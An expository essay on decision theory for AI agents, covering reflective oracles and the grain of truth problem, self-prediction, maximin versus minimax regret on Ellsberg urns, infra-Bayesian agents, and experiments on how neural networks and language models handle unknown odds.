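In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a known repeated game will learn to predict one another, and come to play approximately an equilibrium, if each initially gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. This condition is called a "grain of truth". It is difficult to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

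It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain best replies to their own members. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such class consists of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies has a best reply in the class. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, the best reply may no longer be in the class.

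*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class of strategies that contains every strategy a program can compute, as well as the best replies of Bayesian agents who consider every strategy in the class. The agents can ask a reflective oracle, an imaginary device, whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than a given number p. The program may itself consult the oracle.

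Such an oracle can avoid paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold p in the query. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs whichever the oracle indicates is less likely. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which is the threshold here, so the random answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

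An agent can use the oracle to predict an opponent without simulating it. The agent asks whether the opponent will show heads with probability greater than 1/2, then greater than 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each question halves the range, so ten questions usually locate the probability to within about 0.001. The agent also asks the oracle which of its own options is better. If two options are exactly equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which allows two rational players in matching pennies to each choose heads or tails with equal probability.

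This avoids Nachbar's theorem because, in his neutral lists, every random strategy must have a deterministic partner that always picks an action the random one might have picked. Some strategies that use the oracle have no such partner in the class. Foster and Young's argument fails here because a countable class cannot cover payoffs that vary by arbitrary real amounts. The oracle's random answers can also make two options exactly equal in value.

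According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the missing proof. Bayesian players who know what game they are in and share a reflective oracle eventually play an approximate equilibrium. The players come to face risk, because the probabilities they assign to each other's actions approach the actual ones.

Players who do not know the game may never reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies with dogmatic priors like those that can make AIXI perform badly. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the mismatcher wins only a third of the rounds. Neither experiments, because each expects to lose all future reward if it deviates. Agents that use Thompson sampling do approach equilibrium. They pick a hypothesis at random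 according to its current probability, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again.

### What a reflective oracle would cost

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate one by proposing answers, checking them for consistency and backtracking when they fail. The answers eventually settle, but the program can never determine whether a particular answer will change again. The search also grows very quickly. At the tenth stage, the first ten questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, though the program need not examine them all.

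The players must also share the same oracle. Many oracles meet the definition, and they can give different answers about a program that sometimes runs forever. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It may also be reasonable for copies of one AI system, but much less plausible for rivals built by different companies.

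*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) later described a related oracle for agents that are part of the universe they model. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves without any oracle that agents based on language models will approach equilibrium in repeated games if they learn and respond in certain ways. But the proof assumes a grain of truth and excludes games with no stable pair of fixed actions, such as rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies.

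*Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests that infra-Bayesianism may offer another solution, because the agent would need only a partial model of its opponent. But the agent would then have only a set of probability distributions over the opponent's moves, so it would face ambiguity rather than risk.

### Probabilities for one's own choices

An agent that models the world must also model itself. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that an agent cannot assign probabilities to the options it is still choosing between. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi argues that an agent cannot coherently decide what to do and predict what it will do at the same time.

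The farmer's choice illustrates why betting cannot measure such a credence. When a storm has a probability of 0.3, waiting is worth 73 and harvesting today is worth 60. Suppose a unit of utility is worth a dollar, and someone offers the farmer a ticket that pays $20 for harvesting today. With the ticket, harvesting is worth 80, or 7 more than waiting, so the farmer would pay up to $7 for it. Dividing this price by the $20 prize gives a probability of 0.35 for harvesting. But the farmer is certain to wait without the ticket and to harvest with it.

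In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2018) discuss the thesis that an agent deliberating about an action cannot hold a meaningful credence that she will do it. They argue that the thesis is true if we define credences by bets, as Ramsey did, but that we can easily extend this definition so that the thesis is false.

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Alan Hájek rejects the thesis that agents cannot have credences about what they will choose while they are deliberating. He does so partly because they would then also lack credences about other things that depend on the choice. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence that he will go to Iraq, he can have none that she will worry. He also finds it odd that onlookers could have a credence about his choice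 when he could not, since he usually has better evidence about it than they do.

Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps in credence are familiar and harmless. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning, and a detective thinking over new evidence may for a while have no opinion about who did it. Liu and Price also see a deeper reason for the gap. If someone asks you at breakfast whether you will have toast, and then whether you expect to, that person has in effect asked the same question twice, and you answer both by deciding. Your phone could predict your order from past breakfasts, but they think that whether its prediction counts as your own credence depends largely on what we mean by "agent" and "credence".

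This seems true of machines too. One part of a superintelligence could forecast what another part will decide, and the forecast might help with scheduling, but it would not be a reason to choose the predicted option. Joyce, who allows credences about one's own acts, agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy.

The gap does no harm in most decisions. Savage's theory requires probabilities for states, not acts, and Hájek can compare the holidays by considering what would happen if he chose each one. The thesis also allows an agent to have credences about its later choices, which it needs for long-term planning. Wyeth and colleagues show that an agent with a reflective oracle can hold consistent probabilities for its own future actions and take them into account when choosing its next action.

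The gap matters more when another agent is predicting the choice. Suppose a machine plays the matcher against an opponent who foresees its deliberate choices 90% of the time. The opponent will show heads with probability 0.1 if the machine chooses heads, and 0.9 if it chooses tails. To combine these into an overall probability that the opponent shows heads, the machine needs a probability r that it will choose heads itself. The overall probability would then be 0.1r + 0.9(1 − r) = 0.9 − 0.8r.

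A machine that treated this figure as fixed while it deliberated would keep changing its mind. If r is 0.3, the opponent shows heads with probability 0.66, so heads looks better. But once the machine decides on heads, r becomes 1 and the figure falls to 0.1, so tails looks better. Only r = 0.5 is stable. If the machine instead uses the separate probabilities for each choice, it expects to lose $0.80 either way. It can avoid this expected loss by tossing a coin that the opponent cannot predict.

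### Predictors inside the world they predict

A machine that tried to predict everything would have to predict its own predictions. If it can answer only yes or no, and someone asks whether its next answer will be no, either answer will be wrong.

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert proves general limits of this kind. He shows that devices that observe, predict or remember share a mathematical structure, and calls them inference devices. The limits do not depend on the laws of physics, and Wolpert compares them to the theorem that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he treats the quantity an agent tries to predict as a function of the entire history of the universe that contains the agent.

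Two predictors can also obstruct each other. Suppose the first must always give the same answer as the second, while the second must always give the opposite answer to the first. They cannot both succeed, just as two players cannot both win a round of matching pennies. Wolpert defines a particularly powerful "strong inference device", analogous to a computer that can run any program, and proves that no universe can contain more than one. Two equally capable superintelligences therefore could not both be such devices.

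These limits mean that a machine cannot be guaranteed to be right about everything, but it could still have a very good record. Its answer to a question about next week's weather will not usually affect the weather. When a machine reports probabilities, the difficulty returns only if the report affects the event. If someone asks a machine for the probability that its report will be 1/2 or less, a report of 0.3 makes the event certain and a report of 0.9 makes it impossible. Every possible report is wrong by at least 1/2. The machine still knows exactly what would follow from each report, so its probabilities depend on which report it chooses, but they are not missing.

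The same problem can arise when a forecaster has to announce a prediction about another agent. According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a free agent's choice may not always be predictable, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it does not decide at random. An agent determined to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts will falsify every forecast it hears. This requires no unknown physics, unlike Aaronson's proposal about human choice. A forecaster who keeps the prediction secret may still be right.

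## Decision rules for agents without exact probabilities

A player in matching pennies can break even on average by tossing a fair coin, without assigning a probability to the opponent's next move. Decision theorists have proposed more general rules for agents that know only a range of probabilities. These rules let an agent choose without first settling on exact probabilities, but they have drawbacks.

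### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin expected utility ranks acts by their expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the agent's set:

maximin value of a = min EU_P(a), with the minimum running over all distributions P in the set.

The farmer in the valley without weather records knows only that the probability of a storm is between 0.2 and 0.6. Waiting for the crop to ripen has an expected value between 46 and 82, while harvesting today is worth 60 whatever the weather. A farmer who follows maximin compares the lowest expected value of waiting, 46, with 60 and harvests today.

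A farmer who follows minimax regret waits instead. An act's regret under a given distribution is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best available act's, and the rule is to choose the act whose greatest regret is smallest. Harvesting today has a greatest regret of 82 − 60 = 22, when the probability of a storm is 0.2. Waiting has a greatest regret of 60 − 46 = 14, when the probability is 0.6.

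The rules also conflict in medicine. Suppose an old treatment succeeds with probability 0.5 and a new one with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and the doctor has no basis for narrowing the range.

| Choice | Success rate if the new treatment works 30% of the time | Success rate if it works 90% of the time | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
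| New treatment for everyone | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| New treatment for two thirds | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

A doctor who follows maximin keeps the old treatment, because its 50% success rate is better than the new treatment's worst case of 30%. One who follows minimax regret and must treat everyone alike chooses the new treatment. If the doctor can divide the patients, let x be the share who get the new treatment. The regret is 0.4(1 − x) if the new treatment works 90% of the time, and 0.2x if it works 30% of the time. The greatest regret is smallest when these are equal, at x = 2/3. With 300 patients, the expected number of recoveries is then at most 40 below the best achievable, compared with 60 if everyone gets the new treatment and 120 if everyone gets the old one.

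A doctor with an exact credence would usually not divide the patients, except to learn something. If every success rate from 0.3 to 0.9 seemed equally likely, the new treatment would have an expected success rate of 0.6, and every patient would get it. But if the doctor divides the patients at random, the results narrow the range for later patients.

Maximin can be extremely cautious. A doctor who follows it would reject a new treatment that works between 49% and 99% of the time in favour of an old one that works 50% of the time. One objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two acts can depend on a third that the agent does not choose. Suppose a third treatment works 80% of the time if the new one works 30% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the new one works 90% of the time. The new treatment's greatest regret rises to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, while the old one's stays at 0.4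 and the third one's is 0.8. A doctor who follows minimax regret and must treat everyone alike would then switch from the new treatment to the old. A defender can answer that the third treatment is relevant even if nobody receives it, because it makes being wrong about the new one worse.

### The usual choices on Ellsberg's urn

Maximin reproduces the choices that Ellsberg predicted for an urn with 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black cannot win if all 20 are white, so the maximin agent bets on red. A bet on "black or white" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "red or white" wins with probability only 1/3 if all 20 are black, so the agent prefers "black or white". It can have both preferences because it assumes an urn without black balls when it evaluates the bet on black and an urn without white balls when it evaluates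 the bet on "red or white".

An agent that follows minimax regret is indifferent in both cases. If it bets on red, it gives up 1/3 when all 20 balls are black, and if it bets on black, it gives up 1/3 when they are all white. Both bets in the other pair also have a maximum regret of 1/3. Therefore, not every rule for choosing under ambiguity leads an agent to avoid unknown odds.

People's choices can fit maximin without their following it. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 Ellsberg experiments in which the median share of ambiguity-averse subjects was 59%. But in an experiment described in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022), 18 of 27 subjects made Ellsberg-type choices that none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion can explain. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people's choices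 were as consistent with expected utility when the probabilities were unknown as when they were known, although unknown probabilities left more for rival theories to explain.

### Soares's case against maximin

Soares, who regards Knightian uncertainty as a label for the limits of a finite agent, argues against maximin in *Knightian Uncertainty: A Rejection of the MMEU Rule*. (MMEU stands for maximizing minimum expected utility.) He objects that the rule does not even make an agent cautious. In his Game of Drawers, the agent faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B holds $2 in Box 1 and $10 in Box 2. Drawer A in Box 1 holds a gamble that loses $1,000 in 99% of cases but has a rare prize so large that the gamble is worth more than $2 on average. (The prize must exceed $99,200.)

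Box 1 is worse than Box 2, so a maximin agent chooses as if it faced Box 1. Drawer A has the higher expected value in Box 1, so the agent takes a gamble that it will almost certainly lose. Soares expects that most people would open drawer B and be sure of winning something. The agent is cautious only about which box it faces, and it still maximizes expected utility when it knows the odds.

An agent also cannot apply maximin to all of its uncertainty. Soares points out that in the true worst case, physics is not what it has seemed and everyone is about to suffer forever, whichever drawer the agent chooses. The agent must therefore limit maximin to some of its uncertainty, and he considers any such limit arbitrary. Someone who thinks that evidence can support a range of probabilities can reply that the agent should use maximin only where the evidence doesn't support exact ones. How convincing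 this reply is depends on the earlier dispute about whether a perfect reasoner would have imprecise beliefs.

In another of his examples, a tennis match is already over, and the agent thinks its credence that a certain player won should be either 0 or 1. A maximin agent would refuse to bet on either player even at odds of a billion to one, because each bet loses in the worst case. The agent can partly avoid this problem by tossing a fair coin to decide which player to back, since it then has an even chance of winning the bet whoever won the match. But after the toss it holds a bet on a particular player, and the worst case is again that it loses.

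Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. He would give up a slightly higher average payout to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $898, because losing that much would hurt more than the small gain would help. He would also play defensively if he had evidence of an adversary, but he thinks a maximin agent must play defensively forever. That is true only if the agent's set of probabilities never shrinks. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) explain in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that the priors in the set become more alike as evidence accumulates, so taking the worst of them makes less difference. Maximin gives up the most expected payoff where such evidence never arrives.

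Soares accepts maximin as a rule of thumb for people because they tend to be overconfident and to forget that extra money is worth less to the rich. An ideal agent would make neither mistake, so these reasons would not apply to it.

### Changes of plan and free information

Combining bets can remove ambiguity. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that people lose their aversion to Ellsberg's unknown odds when they have to make both of his choices together on a single draw. Betting on red and on "black or white" pays exactly one dollar whatever the ball's colour, and so does betting on black and on "red or white".

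A maximin agent, which chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected payoff, can end up worse off if it considers bets separately rather than together. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs $0.50 and pays $1.10 on heads, and another costs $0.50 and pays $1.10 on tails. The agent rejects each bet on its own because the expected payout could be as low as $0.44, but taking both would guarantee a profit of $0.10.

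| Offer | Expected gain if the chance of heads is 0.4 | Expected gain if it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | −$0.06 | $0.16 |
| Bet on tails | $0.16 | −$0.06 |
| Both bets | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| One bet, which a fair coin selects | $0.05 | $0.05 |

A maximin agent refuses either bet when it is offered alone, since each loses $0.06 on average in the worst case, but it accepts the pair, which guarantees $0.10. If the bets arrive one after the other and the agent foresees both, it accepts both, as Elga conceded for his similar bets on the weather. But if the second offer is a surprise, the agent refuses both and misses the $0.10.

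In the last row of the table, the agent agrees in advance to take whichever bet a separate, fair coin selects. This is worth $0.05 on average whatever the first coin's bias, so a maximin agent plans to accept. Once it sees whether the fair coin has selected the bet on heads or the bet on tails, though, its worst case is −$0.06 either way, and it wants to withdraw. An agent that foresees this would pay up to $0.05 not to learn which bet it has, even though the information is free and gives it no evidence about the first coin. The person in White's puzzle could have a similar reason not to look at a coin.

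One reply is that the agent should choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. It then takes the selected bet and gains $0.05 on average. Critics object that such an agent hardly differs from an expected utility maximizer, because the complete class theorem implies that any undominated plan is best under some prior. That is true of each decision problem separately, but the prior can change from one problem to another, depending on the options. The agent still refuses the bet on heads or the bet on tails when it is the only one offered. An expected utility maximizer would do the same only if each offer made it suspect that the bookmaker knew something.

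The agent can also avoid changing its plans by enlarging its set of probabilities. Suppose it allows that the first coin's chance of heads might be 0.4 whenever the fair coin selects the bet on heads, and 0.6 whenever it selects the bet on tails. The plan to accept is then worth −$0.06 in the worst case both before and after the fair coin is tossed, so the agent refuses both times and has no reason to avoid looking at the result. Refusing makes sense if someone who knows the first coin's bias secretly controls the selection. If the fair coin is independent, the agent gives up $0.05 to guard against manipulation it has no reason to suspect.

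### Infra-Bayesianism

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, a hypothesis might specify that storms come in 20% of even-numbered weeks and allow anything in odd-numbered ones. The agent values a plan at its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set.

The agent can still use ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Suppose the farmer has two hypotheses. Under the first, the probability of a storm is between 0.1 and 0.2, so waiting is worth at least 82. Under the second, it is between 0.4 and 0.6, so waiting is worth at least 46. If the farmer considers the two hypotheses equally likely, waiting is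 worth at least 0.5 × 82 + 0.5 × 46 = 64, which is better than harvesting today for 60. If the farmer has no basis for weighing one hypothesis against the other, the farmer can count on only 46 from waiting, so harvesting today is better.

This approach is attractive because a hypothesis can be true without being complete. If the real environment is one of the distributions in the set, the agent's plan earns on average at least the value the agent calculated, even if the agent never learns which distribution is real. The farmer who allowed only for storm rates of 40% and 60%, when the true rate was 50%, could instead assume that the probability of a storm each week is between 40% and 60%. This assumption is true, and it leads the farmer to harvest every week, which is the right choice at 50%. If the true rate were 40%, harvesting would yield 4 units a week less than waiting.

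The guarantee fails if the real environment lies outside the set, as it would if an unknown fungus could destroy the crop. A wider set is safer but gives a weaker guarantee. If the probability of a storm could be anything from 0 to 1, the agent is guaranteed only that waiting is worth at least 10, which is not very useful. Infra-Bayesianism thus requires only a true partial description of the environment, which is easier to provide than an exact model, but someone still has to provide it.

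The theory also addresses the problem of changed plans. When new information rules out some possibilities, an infra-Bayesian agent still counts what its plan would have earned in them and adds this to the value of its remaining options. Suppose it planned to accept whichever bet the fair coin selected, and the coin selects the bet on heads. For each possible bias of the first coin, the agent adds half the expected gain from the bet on heads to half the gain it would have expected from the bet on tails.

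If the agent accepts, the total is $0.05 whatever the bias. If it refuses, only the half from the bet on tails remains, which is $0.08 if the chance of heads is 0.4 but −$0.03 if it is 0.6. Accepting has the better worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan and has no reason to avoid looking. But its choice then depends on a bet it now knows it will never make, so this approach is open to Elga's objection to letting past options affect present choices.

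### Testing infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes, where the agent chooses repeatedly but its choices do not change the situation it faces next.

In one test, an infra-Bayesian agent chose between two levers. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, possibly set by an adversary, so past payouts could not be used to predict future ones. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It could miss out on at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per step, whereas an agent that always pulled the first lever could miss out on 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

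This is weak evidence of an advantage over classical agents, because the agent that did worse started out certain of a single pair of probabilities that favoured the first lever. The paper acknowledges that an agent that treated all the permitted pairs as equally likely would also have pulled the second lever.

The most informative test gave the agent two levers, one of which could be a trap. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a safe world there was no other effect, but in a risky world each pull of the 0.7 lever also had a small chance of a 1,000-point penalty. The reported figures imply that this chance was 1% and that each run lasted 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which lever was which, but not to whether the world was risky. The classical agents also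 had a prior for whether the world was risky, which was accurate in some runs and badly wrong in others. The classical results below are for agents that always chose the lever with the higher expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Classical, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Classical, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
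| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Classical, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In a risky world, each pull of the trapped lever adds 9.6 to the regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent and the classical agent with the accurate prior typically pulled it once each. The classical agent with the wrong prior typically pulled it more than 60 times. Aryal and colleagues also tried classical agents that explore by Thompson sampling, but with the wrong prior, these still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

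In a safe world, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse lever 99 times out of 100. It learned which lever gave the higher reward and then avoided it, because no number of safe pulls could rule out the trap. Its designers intended this behavior, but it gives up a lot of reward if 99% of worlds are safe.

The classical agent also failed only because its prior greatly underestimated the risk. Once an agent knows which lever gives the higher reward, pulling that lever is worth 0.7 − 10r on average, where r is the probability that the world is risky. This is less than the other lever's 0.3 whenever r is above 0.04, so a classical agent that considered a trap only 5% likely would have avoided that lever. Worst-case reasoning protects an agent whose prior is far too optimistic, but a moderately cautious prior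 would also prevent this failure.

The team also tested its agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor forecasts the agent's choice. The agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1. The closed box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 10(1 − α) + 1, so the closed box alone is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested planning around a predictor, not choosing without known probabilities.

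### Training an agent to notice unknown odds

Developers usually do not write a decision rule into an AI system, so its attitude to ambiguity depends on its training. In meta-learning, a neural network with memory trains on many different tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones. In theory, training that maximizes the average reward produces an agent that acts like a Bayesian whose prior matches the mix of training tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that such an agent is neutral towards ambiguity, which means it acts as if it knew the odds even in a situation unlike any in its training.

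In one experiment, a group of 20 networks learned to value urns that each held ten marbles. Green marbles were worth 1, red ones -1 and white ones 0. The networks started with different random settings but learned to give nearly the same values to familiar urns. They gave different values to urns with marbles of a new colour, and the differences grew with the number of new marbles.

Another network then learned to choose between two urns using only the average of the group's values and how widely they varied. In its training, some urns contained blue marbles, which the group had never seen. The team then tested the system on yellow marbles, which were new to all the networks. If blue marbles had brought losses, the system avoided urns with many yellow marbles, and if blue marbles had brought large gains, it preferred those urns. The same pattern appeared in a simulated room, where agents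 collected more marbles of an unfamiliar colour if an earlier unfamiliar colour had turned out well, and fewer if it had turned out badly. The agents with bad experiences also collected slightly fewer of the marbles they knew to be good.

This shows that developers can train a system to recognize when it lacks knowledge and respond cautiously. But the system based its caution on how earlier surprises had turned out, which is a kind of statistic about unfamiliar things. That caution will work well if future surprises resemble past ones, but a system whose earlier surprises all turned out well will readily approach a dangerous one.

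### Language models and ambiguity

Language models mostly handle known odds well, especially if they reason at length before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested 20 models and found that reasoning models came close to maximizing the expected payoff, whether they were given the odds or had to infer them from past outcomes. Models trained mainly for conversation did much worse and were sensitive to wording and order.

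Models can also act on their own probability estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered them contracts for tasks and asked how likely they were to succeed. Their decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, which is how an agent behaves when it treats its credences as known odds. The estimates themselves were not necessarily accurate.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B to make Ellsberg's choices between bets with known and unknown odds, 100 times each. All four made the ambiguity-averse choices every time, far more uniformly than people do. Yet GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to questions about probability and evidence. The team conjectures that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while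 more data and computation improve their beliefs. Telling models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility made their answers modestly more rational overall.

The contrast is even clearer in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that the model switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble as soon as the gamble had the higher expected value. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. This preference weakened when the team altered the model's internal activity to induce something like sadness, and strengthened slightly when they prompted it to feel sad.

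These results do not prove that the models follow maximin, or even that they violate expected utility. An agent that considers black and white balls equally likely is indifferent between Ellsberg's bets, so it can break the tie by choosing the known odds every time. A better test would raise the prize on the unknown odds from $1 to $1.05. An indifferent agent would switch to the unknown odds, while a maximin agent would still choose the known ones. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measured how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility on similar urns, but its method assumes that a model has a single set of probabilities, so it cannot detect ambiguity aversion.

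The models in these Ellsberg tests are also small or well behind the best systems of late 2026. Their choices are better evidence of how training on human text and feedback affects models than of how greater intelligence would change an agent's attitude to unknown odds.
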